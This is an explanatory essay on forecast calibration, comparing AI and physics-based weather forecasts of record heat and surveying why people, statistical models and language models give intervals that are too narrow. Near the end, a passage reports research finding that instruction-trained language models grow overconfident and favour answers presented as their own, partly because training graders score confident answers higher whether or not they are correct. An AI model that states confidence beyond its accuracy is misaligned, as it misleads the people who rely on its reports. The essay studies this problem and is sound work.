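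The p-value of 0.04 for occurrence at 15 mm is also hard to interpret. With 400 exceedances, it means the forecast number of exceedances was off by roughly 10%. The tests treat all the forecasts as independent, although one storm can bring heavy rain to dozens of stations on the same day. If exceedances at different stations on the same day had a correlation of only 0.1, the data would contain about a twelfth as much information, and the p-value would be about 0.55.

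#### What small samples leave undecided

Tail calibration describes what happens as the threshold rises without limit, but a real record has too few cases above a high threshold to judge. Lowering the threshold provides more cases, though they may not behave like real extremes. Allen and colleagues call the choice a compromise, and nobody had yet developed a formal test of tail calibration that chooses the threshold from the data.

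If a set of forecasts implies only five exceedances, occurrence ratios from 0.2 to 2 are compatible with good forecasts. Estimating the ratio to within 20% requires about 100 independent exceedances. For a level that a river exceeds once a century, collecting that many would take about 10,000 years of forecasts.

Pooling many rivers or stations is the only practical way to collect enough extreme events, but errors at different places can cancel out, as the unfocused forecaster's errors did. The rainfall study has fewer than four exceedances of 15 mm per station, too few to check each station separately.

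## A full evaluation: AI and physics-based forecasts of record heat

Heat is one of the few hazards for which pooling many places gives a large sample of records. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) counted 162,751 cases in 2020 in which a land grid cell broke its heat record for that month. The paper appeared in April 2026 and started a dispute about whether AI weather models can forecast such events. By October, researchers had moved from point forecasts to whole distributions, and the conclusion about heat had largely reversed.

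A physics-based weather model solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and repeat that step to reach a week or more. Most train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a weather model. They have no equations that would still apply to weather outside that archive, so they might fail when the weather breaks a record.

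### Point forecasts of records

Zhang and colleagues tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, against HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. They defined a record as a value more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same grid cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. Over all days of 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, but for record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The gap on records was widest in the first few days.

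The AI forecasts were usually too cool when temperatures broke heat records, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the temperature exceeded the previous record. The AI models also forecast fewer records than occurred. Zhang and colleagues inferred that the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme values in the training data. They expected AI models that forecast distributions to have similar trouble because those models train on the same archive. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

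Zhang and colleagues knew that evaluating forecasts only on record days can favor forecasters who exaggerate, so they added two checks. First, they raised and lowered each model's forecasts and counted hits and false alarms. When the models caught the same share of records, a larger share of HRES's warnings were correct. Second, they kept only the cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES again had smaller errors.

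### What the training penalty explains

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the AI models and HRES were forecasting different things. Developers train models such as GraphCast to minimize squared error, so the models learn to forecast the mean of possible outcomes, which smooths out extremes. HRES is a single simulation of the atmosphere, so it represents one possible future.

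Suppose the correct distribution for a day's temperature is normal, with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The temperature exceeds the record on 16% of such days. A model that forecasts the mean gives 38 °C each time, so it never forecasts a record. Single simulations drawn from the distribution exceed 40 °C on 16% of these days, so they forecast records at the right frequency. The training penalty can therefore explain why the AI models forecast too few records.

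It doesn't explain why HRES had smaller errors when records fell. On those days the temperature averages about 41 °C, so the mean forecast of 38 °C is about 3 °C too low. The simulations also average 38 °C on those days, because their random variation is unrelated to that of the real weather. Their root-mean-square error is 3.8 °C, compared with 3.2 °C for the mean forecast.

Wessel and colleagues report that HRES was hotter than the average of ECMWF's own ensemble in more than 80% of record cases, and attribute this to the smoothing effect of averaging. But a randomly chosen member of a well-behaved ensemble would be hotter than the average only about half the time, so HRES must have had some other advantage. In 2022 it ran on a finer grid than the ensemble and started from ECMWF's best estimate of the atmosphere. The researchers also checked HRES against data from its own forecasting system.

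### Two versions of the truth

Thermometers don't cover every grid cell, so evaluators compare forecasts with an estimate of the actual weather. One such estimate, ERA5, uses an older weather model at a resolution of about 31 km. Another is ECMWF's operational analysis, which has a resolution of about 9 km and is the starting point for HRES forecasts. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice by checking the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against the operational analysis.

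Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against both references. The table shows the root-mean-square errors of forecasts made two days ahead for the same set of ERA5 records.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against operational analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against operational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
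| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For the same heat forecasts and cases, HRES is the worst of the four models against ERA5 and the best against the operational analysis. When each model is scored against its usual reference, the error is 0.87 °C for HRES and 1.42 to 1.48 °C for the AI models. Zhang and colleagues also tested all models against the operational analysis, and HRES did best there too, which is consistent with this table.

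The reversal also appears in the cases where HRES and an AI model both forecast a heat record, so Zhang and colleagues' second check is inconclusive for heat. Their result for wind is more robust, because HRES had the smallest errors against either reference when wind records were broken.

The set of heat records depends on the reference dataset. On this grid, ERA5 has 7,754 heat records in 2020 and the operational analysis has 4,102, but only 2,548 are in both.

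### Turning point forecasts into distributions

A model whose forecasts are always too cool may still be useful for predicting record heat. If the record is 40 °C and the model forecasts 37 °C before every day that reaches 41 °C, and less before all other days, it never forecasts a new record. But anyone who has compared its past forecasts with the outcomes can use it to predict every one.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, measure this kind of information with the weighted potential CRPS. For each model, place and lead time, they apply isotonic regression to a year of point forecasts and outcomes. This finds the distributions with the lowest average CRPS, subject to the constraint that a higher point forecast never leads to a lower distribution. They then score those distributions with the threshold-weighted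 CRPS, using the record as the threshold. Because they convert every model's point forecasts in this way, the score does not penalize a model for forecasting the mean.

GraphCast beat HRES in 2020, measured against ERA5, for every kind of monthly temperature, wind, air pressure and rain record examined. This held at every lead time from one to ten days.

The score is called "potential" because Biegert and colleagues fitted the distributions to the same outcomes they used for scoring, which no real forecaster can do. Distributions fitted to earlier years would contain only temperatures that had already occurred, so they would give any new record a probability of zero. The score therefore measures how well a model's forecasts distinguish more extreme days from less extreme ones, but it doesn't provide a way to forecast records.

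Zhang then joined Biegert and colleagues for a further test, using records from 2022 and the operational analysis for every model. HRES performed best when they evaluated only days with records. Under the weighted potential CRPS, it was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead at longer ones. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, while HRES's were mostly false alarms. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about how to count misses and false alarms.

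### Ensemble against ensemble

Some newer AI models produce ensembles, so evaluators can compare distributions directly. Wessel and colleagues tested two Google models, WeatherNext 2 (64 members) and WeatherGen (56 members), which is an operational version of GenCast. They compared both with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble, before and after a standard statistical correction.

The test covered forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, made from 12 hours to five days ahead, on a grid with cells about 28 km across. The thresholds were set from ERA5 data for 1979–2017, separately for each cell, month and hour of the day, and the scores included every case, whether or not the temperature broke a record. The operational analysis served as the truth. In the table, the Brier skill and the occurrence ratio are for forecasts 72 hours ahead, and the last column gives the range over all lead times.

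| Forecast | Brier skill on records | Occurrence ratio for records | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 0% (reference) | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The physics-based ensemble greatly underestimated the chance of records, which occurred 1.48 times as often as it forecast (an occurrence ratio of 1.48). If it underestimated every probability by the same factor, a forecast chance of 10% would really be about 15%, and a hospital with a cost-loss ratio of 12% would fail to prepare when it should. WeatherNext 2's probabilities were almost exactly right on average. Both AI models were also well calibrated for how far temperatures exceeded the record.

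The last column is the hardest to interpret because it includes only days on which a record fell. Even a perfect 50-member ensemble will miss some records entirely. If forecasts are normal and the old record is one standard deviation above the forecast mean, the temperature will exceed every member on 12% of the days that break it. If the old record is two standard deviations above the mean, that rises to 60%. The corrected ensemble has about the fewest misses in the table because it forecast too many records, and the false alarms lowered its Brier skill.

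#### A spread that was too small

The physics-based ensemble did badly on records partly because it was underdispersed. Wessel and colleagues divided the standard deviation of its members by the root-mean-square error of their average, a ratio that should be 1. It was 0.65 to 0.70 at short lead times and rose to about 0.88 after five days. If errors were normally distributed and unbiased, a nominal 90% interval with these ratios would contain about 71% to 75% of outcomes at short lead times and 85% after five days. In practice, temperatures were more often unexpectedly high than unexpectedly low, and unexpected heat is the more harmful error in a heatwave.

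For London on July 19, 2022, for example, all the models gave similar forecasts about four and a half days ahead. As the day approached, the members of the physics-based ensemble converged on temperatures that were too low. At 36 and 12 hours ahead, all 50 members forecast temperatures below the one London reached. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still gave that temperature a substantial probability.

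#### Checking against weather stations

The reference data affected this comparison too. Only 40% of the records in the operational analysis were also records in ERA5. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, both AI models lost most of their advantage in mountainous areas, and at 72 hours the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score on records. Developers had tuned both AI models on the operational analysis. In 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 scored better than the physics-based ensemble when evaluated against ERA5, but worse when evaluated against the operational analysis.

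Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. Both analyses use station data, so this wasn't a fully independent test, but no model had trained on the stations directly. WeatherNext 2's Brier skill on station records was 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen's was 7% and 16%. Between 62% and 63% of the records exceeded every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 50% to 52% for the AI models. These smaller gains are a better guide to what a city could expect than the 24% in the table.

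### Farther beyond the record

If AI models' forecasts are capped near the highest values in their training data, they should get worse relative to physics-based forecasts as records are broken by larger margins. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested this on forecasts for 2022 from four AI ensembles: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. They raised the threshold above the 1979–2021 record in steps, measured in standard deviations of each place's yearly highs for the same calendar month.

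For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble's with the threshold at the record, and 55% to 62% better with the threshold two standard deviations above it. Ten days ahead, the advantage was 2% to 10% at the record and 26% to 46% at the higher threshold. The advantage grew with the threshold at both lead times, whereas a cap on the AI forecasts should make it shrink.

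Only 28 of the 5,129 cases of record heat in this ERA5 sample exceeded the record by at least two standard deviations, and some of those were probably neighboring cells in the same heatwave. WeatherNext 2's growing advantage came mainly from days when nothing so extreme happened. Two days ahead, the physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied about eight times as many of these very hot cases as ERA5 contains. WeatherNext 2 scored much better over all days, but its ordinary CRPS on the 28 cases was 18% worse than the ensemble's.

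Avoiding false alarms benefits anyone who would have paid to act on them. But some of these false alarms may have come from using ERA5 as the reference data. Where the physics-based model's climate is slightly warmer than ERA5's, an ordinary hot day in the model can look like a record. This difference may also help explain why the same ensemble forecast too few records in Wessel and colleagues' test and far too many extreme ones here.

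Scoring the forecasts against the operational analysis instead removed much of the AI ensembles' advantage at the record itself. The three that started from ERA5 then generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble at that threshold, though most of them did better than it at higher thresholds. WeatherNext 2, which starts from the operational analysis, had the most consistent advantage. It beat the physics-based ensemble on heat records against both references on this coarse grid, and against weather stations in Wessel and colleagues' study.

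The AI ensembles' results were weaker for wind. With the threshold at the record and a lead time of two days, three of them were 16% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. With the threshold two standard deviations beyond the record and a lead time of ten days, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were both about 5% worse, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better than the physics-based ensemble.

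### Records that are new in one place only

The United Kingdom first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but the training data of a global model included many examples of such heat elsewhere. The Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, an October 2026 announcement from the University of Chicago, says that AI models can forecast events new to one region by learning from others. Pedram Hassanzadeh, one of the researchers, told Smart Cities Dive (2026) that nobody had expected or designed this ability. The models could use tropical cyclones in one ocean, such as the Atlantic, to predict them in another. The researchers reached the same conclusion from Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024, which Zhang and colleagues also cite as a success for GraphCast.

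This makes a fixed cap at each place's old record less plausible. It also limits what the tests of 2022 can show, since most local records may resemble weather from somewhere else in the archive. An event stronger than anything in the training data for any region is a harder test. The University of Chicago's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* describes a 2025 study that found neural networks can't forecast events beyond the scope of their training data. The two findings are compatible, because an AI model may forecast London's first 40 °C day well and still fail on a cyclone stronger than any on record.

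### One year, one kind of weather

Both October studies tested the models on the same heatwaves from 2022, so they aren't independent confirmations. Regional results from a single year also depend heavily on that year's weather. For example, WeatherGen's Brier skill on records was only 1% to 2% in Australia, and a different summer there could easily change that. Physics World reports that Zhang and Engelke's team is now evaluating AI ensembles as well.

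The grids are also coarse for local decisions. Cells in Van Velthoven and colleagues' study are about 170 km across at the equator, so a single cell can average a hot city with the cooler countryside around it.

There is much less evidence for other hazards. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies and found mixed results for extreme rain. AI models predicted the paths of tropical cyclones well but often underestimated their strength. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three AI models matched a US physics-based model on the storm's path but underestimated its low-level winds. Most of the rain studies compared point forecasts, so the objection about smoothing applies to them too.

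Messori and colleagues still judge physics-based models better at forecasting record-breaking events. Their formal review excludes preprints, so it omits the October ensemble comparisons. For heat, those comparisons are better evidence than the earlier point forecasts because they score probabilities on all days and against more than one reference. They don't show that AI could replace physics-based systems, since the AI forecasts in both studies started from analyses those systems produce.

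### Heatwaves several weeks ahead

The average of a physics-based ensemble can also hide extremes. ECMWF's *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to August 2026* (2026) reviews forecasts for western Europe's warmest summer on record. It compares the ensemble's average with weekly temperatures over most of France, where four heatwaves occurred, in the weeks beginning May 25, June 22, July 6 and August 10.

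One week ahead, the ensemble average followed the temperatures closely. Two weeks ahead, it captured the timing of the first three heatwaves but missed the one in August and the cool spell between the first two. At longer lead times, it correctly indicated a warm summer but gave little guidance about which weeks would be hottest.

The average of a good ensemble should behave this way when the timing of heatwaves is unpredictable. Suppose each week has a 20% chance of being 8 °C warmer than normal and is otherwise 1 °C warmer. The average forecast is then 2.4 °C above normal every week and never shows a heatwave. A health service with a cost-loss ratio of 10% should prepare every week because the chance of a heatwave is above 10%, but it can't learn that chance from the average alone.

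## Why stated intervals are so often too narrow

ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had too small a spread for temperatures a few days ahead. Students, finance executives, economists and AI systems also often give intervals that are too narrow, containing the outcome less often than their nominal level implies. Such overconfident intervals do most harm to users with low cost-loss ratios, who depend on outcomes forecast as rare being rare.

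### People

Alpert and Raiffa (1982), in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, asked people for 1% and 99% quantiles, which form a 98% interval, for quantities they were unlikely to know exactly. About 20 of the 1,000 true values should have fallen outside these intervals, but 426 did, so coverage was 57%. Another group gave 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles, and 40% of the true values still fell outside, nearly the same share as for the 98% intervals.

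Soll and Klayman (2004) found the same fault in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, using questions such as when the first hot-air balloon flew. Some of their participants' intervals were 40% as wide as they should have been, given how much the participants knew. If errors are normally distributed, an 80% interval that narrow contains the answer 39% of the time.

Experts can also set their intervals too narrow when forecasting in their own field, which trivia questions may not represent well. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from US finance chiefs over ten years. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return 36% of the time. The executives lowered the bottom of their intervals when markets were turbulent, but those were the times when the intervals contained the actual return least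 often.

The 13,300 forecasts provide far fewer than 13,300 independent tests, because everyone surveyed in the same quarter was forecasting the same return. Ten years of annual returns provide only about ten independent outcomes. But correct 80% intervals would have less than a 1% chance of containing four or fewer of ten outcomes, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

Professional economists are overconfident too. Campbell and Moore (2024), in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, examined more than 16,000 forecasts from a long-running US survey. On average, the forecasters were 53% confident in their forecasts, but they were right only 23% of the time.

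### Statistical models

Case forecasts sent to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub did worst while a wave was growing, when fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside their 95% intervals. Suppose a county has had a steady 1,000 cases a week, and a model fitted to those weeks gives an interval of 600 to 1,600 for four weeks ahead. If cases start growing by 25% a week, there will be about 2,440 in the fourth week. Every model fitted to the same steady weeks will probably forecast too low, and models fitted to weeks of growth will tend to forecast too high near the peak.

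Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, ran a longer test using 13 years of daily records from the storage company Backblaze, covering 504,624 disk drives and 31,881 failures. They forecast how many drives of each model would fail in each of nine successive periods, eight full years and a final half-year. One version of the forecast assumed that drives fail independently at a rate that depends on their age and model. Another let the failure rate change over time for the whole fleet and vary from year to year for each model. The table covers 169 cases in which a drive model already had at least 20 recorded failures.

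| Version | Coverage of 95% intervals | Outcomes below and above the interval | Typical width, relative to expected failures | Fleet totals inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 44% | 25% and 30% | 0.58 | 2 of 9 years |
| With shared good and bad years | 92% | 0% and 8% | 2.24 | 8 of 9 years |

In these cases, the first version forecast 97% of the actual total number of failures and the second forecast 99%, so checking only the average would not have revealed a problem with the first. But its 95% interval for failures across the fleet in 2022 was 2,083 to 2,386, and 2,996 drives failed. The second version's interval was 1,168 to 3,635, which included the actual number.

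The 92% may be somewhat too high. Amer and Long also used the nine test years while developing their models, and their forecasts relied on how long the drives actually ran during each test year, which a manager wouldn't know in advance.

General-purpose AI models for time series also often give intervals that are too narrow. Across 97 test settings, the 80% intervals of *TinyCast* (2026) contained 68% of outcomes overall. Coverage was 83% for short forecasts, 67% for medium ones and 60% for long ones, so the intervals were slightly too wide for short forecasts and much too narrow for medium and long ones.

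### Language models

A user can ask a language model for an interval as easily as for a single number. Researchers have tested these intervals on three very different kinds of question.

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from school science contests. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the answer only has to be the right power of ten (10¹³). In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economic studies and asked them to predict the results, which came out after the models' training data ended.

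| Test | Models | Nominal level | Coverage | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Three small commercial models | 99% | 65% on average | 500 |
| Hobor and colleagues | Eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 9% to 44% | 400 |
| Vivalt | GPT-5.1 | 80% | 65% | 1,459 |
| Vivalt | Five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 | 80% | 75% to 83% | 862 to 1,459 |

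In FermiEval, asking for a higher confidence level made little difference to how often the intervals contained the answer, as with Alpert and Raiffa's participants. For example, GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained the answer 63% of the time, its 95% intervals 59% and its 99% intervals 64%.

Larger models had higher coverage in the study by Hobor and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 43% of the time, compared with 10% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning widened the intervals on average but did not consistently improve coverage.

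The studies in the table differ in task and wording as well as in model, so the table doesn't establish that newer models have solved the problem. GPT-5.2's 95% intervals contained only 20% of the population statistics, while the slightly older GPT-5.1's 80% intervals contained 65% of the study results. Hobor and colleagues asked for "a 95% confidence interval" in one of their sample questions. For a survey of 500 people in which 18% say yes, a textbook confidence interval extends about 3 percentage points either side. A model may have given an interval of that kind, which covers the survey's sampling error but not the model's own uncertainty about the result. Vivalt instructed models to include both sources of uncertainty.

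Vivalt's results are the best evidence that language models can give well-calibrated intervals. For the five newer models, coverage was statistically indistinguishable from 80%, and wider intervals generally came with larger errors, so the width was informative. But the results come from only 36 papers, and from only 21 for GPT-6 Astra. The test also included no intervals above the 80% level, so it doesn't show whether the models can accurately estimate how often a result will be far outside the usual range.

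Newer models still make intervals too narrow when they analyze data themselves. *CausalDS* (2026) gave twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, artificial datasets with known answers. The models got a numerical task materially wrong in 1,623 cases. In 60% of those cases, the estimate was within 25% of the true value but the 95% interval did not contain the true value. This share was between 54% and 66% for every model. Because it is a share of failures only, it doesn't show how often the intervals contained the true value across all tasks.

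### Too narrow, or in the wrong place

Low coverage can also come from a wrong center, and then most of the misses fall on one side. A 95% interval contains about two-thirds of normally distributed outcomes if it is half as wide as it should be, or if it has the right width but is centered 1.5 standard deviations too low. Doubling the width fixes the first interval. It would raise the second interval's coverage to about 99%, but that interval would still be centered too low and would be wider than necessary.

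The disk forecasts without shared shocks missed about equally often on both sides, so their intervals were clearly too narrow rather than biased. The language models' answers about health were partly biased. On questions drawn from a US health survey, their median estimate was 18% when the true median was 40%.

Good coverage can also hide bias. Amer and Long tried a version of their model that let each drive model's failure rate vary from year to year but kept the fleet's overall rate constant. It forecast 37% too many failures, but its 95% intervals were so wide that they still contained 94% of outcomes.

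#### Forecasts of AI progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Most of them are single numbers:

- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They had reached $100 billion by July.
- In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.
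- The scenario *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Its authors intended the scenario as the most likely course of events, which isn't the same as a median.

These errors are evidence of bias, but they can't show whether anyone's intervals were too narrow. The superforecasters may have thought $100 billion quite likely.

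Todd stated intervals for his own forecasts, and reports that three contained the outcome and two did not. In both misses, he underestimated how fast AI would improve. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the same date, but AI had already reached 53% a year earlier.

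Two of the three intervals that held also concern the end of 2026, so they could still have failed after Todd wrote in October. If all three hold, the result is weak evidence that the intervals were too narrow. Correct 80% intervals would contain three or fewer of five independent outcomes 26% of the time, and forecasts of AI progress are far from independent.

Todd explains his misses by noting that in early 2025, nobody knew whether AI would stay on the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the older, slower one. His forecasts were often about halfway between the two. A median halfway between two trends is reasonable, but the interval has to include the outcomes of both, because neither trend leads to the halfway point. When a forecaster knows of a possible shift but leaves it out of the interval, the problem is width as well as bias.

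One change of trend can make hundreds of forecasts miss in the same direction, so "almost everyone" may have been too slow because of one shared mistake. Forecasts over shorter periods did better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for OSWorld, a test of computer use, was 60% against a result of 72.6%, and the forecast for the hacking test Cybench was 20 points too low. In these two larger misses, forecasters again underestimated progress, as Todd describes.

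#### When the outcome itself changes

An economic forecast can also miss because statisticians later revise the number it was trying to predict. Kuang (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, tested 90% intervals for revised US inflation figures. For core PCE inflation, which excludes food and energy prices, one established method covered 12 of 21 outcomes and badly missed three of the other nine. A method that learned from past revisions covered 18 and missed none badly. For the broader PCE measure, using the full history of revisions helped mainly by positioning the intervals better.

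### Causes in the model and the data

A forecaster who estimates a mean and a standard deviation from past outcomes and treats them as known ignores the uncertainty in both estimates. Suppose the 95% interval is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 sample standard deviations. For normally distributed outcomes, this interval contains 85% of new outcomes if the sample size is five, and 93% if it is 20. When this is the main fault, coverage is low for forecasts based on little data and close to nominal for those based on a lot.

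Short records also lack large outcomes. If the next outcome is interchangeable with the *n* before it, the chance that it falls between the lowest and the highest of them is

(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

If outcomes are independent and come from the same distribution, the chance that the next one falls within the range of past outcomes is 60% with four past outcomes, 82% with ten and 98% with 100. A forecaster with data on only ten floods therefore can't derive a 95% interval without assuming something about the shape of the distribution. When intervals are too narrow because there is too little past data, many of the outcomes that fall outside them are higher or lower than any seen before.

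The same arithmetic may apply to memory. Someone who recalls four similar cases and gives the range of those cases will be right 60% of the time, whatever level the question asks for, which is close to Alpert and Raiffa's results at both of their levels. In *The Naïve Intuitive Statistician*, Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) propose an explanation of this kind, in which people make sensible enough use of the few examples they can recall but assume that those examples show the full spread of possible values.

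#### The wrong model

An interval computed from a model usually assumes that the model is right. In one *CausalDS* task, nearly everyone with a low value of some background variable had received a treatment, and nobody with a very high value had. To estimate the treatment's average effect, the analyst has to guess how people with low values would have fared without treatment, and the answer depends on the shape of the curve they use. The true effect was 0.42. A straight line or a quadratic gave estimates of 0.34 to 0.41, a more flexible curve gave 0.11, and another method gave 0.20 or 0.82.

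Each method comes with its own interval, but none of those intervals includes the uncertainty about which method to use. The extended rating curve at Grand Forks was an assumption with this kind of uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.8 gave estimates of 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 when it did the task three times. The best sign that intervals are too narrow for this reason is that reasonable models disagree by more than their intervals, and a forecaster can check for this before the outcome is known.

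#### Omitted common shocks

Independent errors largely cancel in a total, but shared ones don't. Suppose a company expects *m* of its drives to fail. If drives fail independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution with variance *m*. If the failure rate is also higher or lower for all of the drives together in some years, and this shared variation has a standard deviation of *s* as a fraction of the usual rate, the variance becomes

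*m* + *s*²*m*²

With 100 expected failures and *s* = 0.3, the standard deviation rises from 10 to about 32. A 95% interval that ignores the shared part runs from about 80 to 120 and contains only 46% of outcomes. With four expected failures, the standard deviation rises only from 2.0 to 2.3, and an interval calculated the same way still contains about 90% of outcomes.

Leaving out common shocks therefore harms forecasts most when they are based on a lot of data, whereas ignoring parameter uncertainty matters most when data are scarce. In the disk study, the version without shocks covered 44% of outcomes for drive models with long failure records and 95% for those with fewer than 20 past failures. This pattern is strong evidence that the version lacked a common shock. Misses that occur together are another sign, as in March 2020, when losses at most large US banks repeatedly exceeded their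 value-at-risk.

#### Thin tails

A normal distribution can give good 95% intervals and still be badly wrong about extremes. This happens, for example, when outcomes follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the forecaster uses a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Nominal level | Actual coverage | Misses, compared with the number promised |
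|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.7% | 0.9 times |
| 99% | 97.9% | 2.1 times |
| 99.9% | 98.9% | 11 times |

Someone who checks only the 95% intervals will conclude that they are slightly too wide. Thin tails show up as an excess of misses that grows with the nominal level, and it takes a long record to establish this. Because of this pattern, good 80% intervals, such as those in Vivalt's study, can't reassure a user who needs the 99.9% quantile.

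#### Change over time

Fitting a model to past data means assuming that the future will resemble the past. Conditions can change more over a longer forecast, so coverage falls with lead time, as it did for *TinyCast*. This fall doesn't prove that conditions changed, because a model can also underestimate how ordinary errors accumulate. If several outcomes in a row fall outside the intervals on the same side, a change in conditions is the more likely explanation. The COVID-19 case forecasts failed in this way when each wave began to grow.

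### Causes in the forecaster and the audience

Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1974 that people start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it when they set the ends of an interval. This anchoring would explain why people's intervals hardly widen when they are asked for 99.8% certainty instead of 98%. But it also implies that stating a best guess first should narrow people's intervals, and Soll and Klayman found the opposite. People were less overconfident when they gave the low and high ends as separate estimates, and less still when they also gave a middle estimate. Thinking about each number separately may bring more information to mind.

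Epstein and colleagues propose a related explanation for language models, which they call a "perception tunnel". Each time a user asks for an interval, the model behaves as if it took the quantiles from only part of its own distribution, containing a share β of the probability. An interval with nominal level *p* therefore contains only *p*β of the full distribution. If β is 0.65, coverage would be 59%, 62% and 64% at nominal levels of 90%, 95% and 99%. GPT-4o-mini's figures of 63%, 59% and 64% are close to this. But any explanation in which intervals don't depend on the requested level would fit about as well, so the match doesn't show that the model actually uses only part of its distribution.

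Audiences can also encourage narrow intervals. Yaniv and Foster (1995) found in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* that people often choose a narrow estimate that just misses the truth over a wide one that contains it. Most participants in Teigen and colleagues' lava-flow experiment took a narrower interval to mean greater certainty. A forecaster whose clients think this way has a reason to leave out the less likely outcomes. The incentive may be weaker than it seems, since Gaertig and Simmons found 75% and 95% intervals equally persuasive. If audiences were the main cause of narrow intervals, we would expect forecasters to give wider ones in private, or when their pay depends on a proper scoring rule.

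Developers of AI models face a similar pressure, because users and benchmarks often reward the best single answer. An earlier version of NanoForecast, a small time-series model, for example, had 80% intervals that contained 90% of outcomes on six datasets. In *NanoForecast v0.5* (2026), changes to the training procedure made the point forecasts more accurate, but coverage fell to 51%. The developers advise users to treat the new intervals only as a guide to which forecasts are less certain than others.

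Something similar happens when developers train a text-predicting language model to follow instructions. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six models before and after this training on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 13 points. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Earlier research they cite found that the systems that grade answers during training often score confident ones higher, whether or not they are correct. The experiment measured confidence in chosen answers rather than stated intervals, so this training is only a possible cause of narrow intervals.

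### Intervals that are about right, or too wide

The same people can appear more or less overconfident depending on how a question is asked. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that a quantity lay in a given interval, instead of producing an interval themselves. A person may therefore have a fairly accurate sense of their own uncertainty and still be bad at choosing the endpoints of an interval to express it. For the same reason, coverage measured with one kind of question shouldn't be treated as a fixed trait of a person or a language model.

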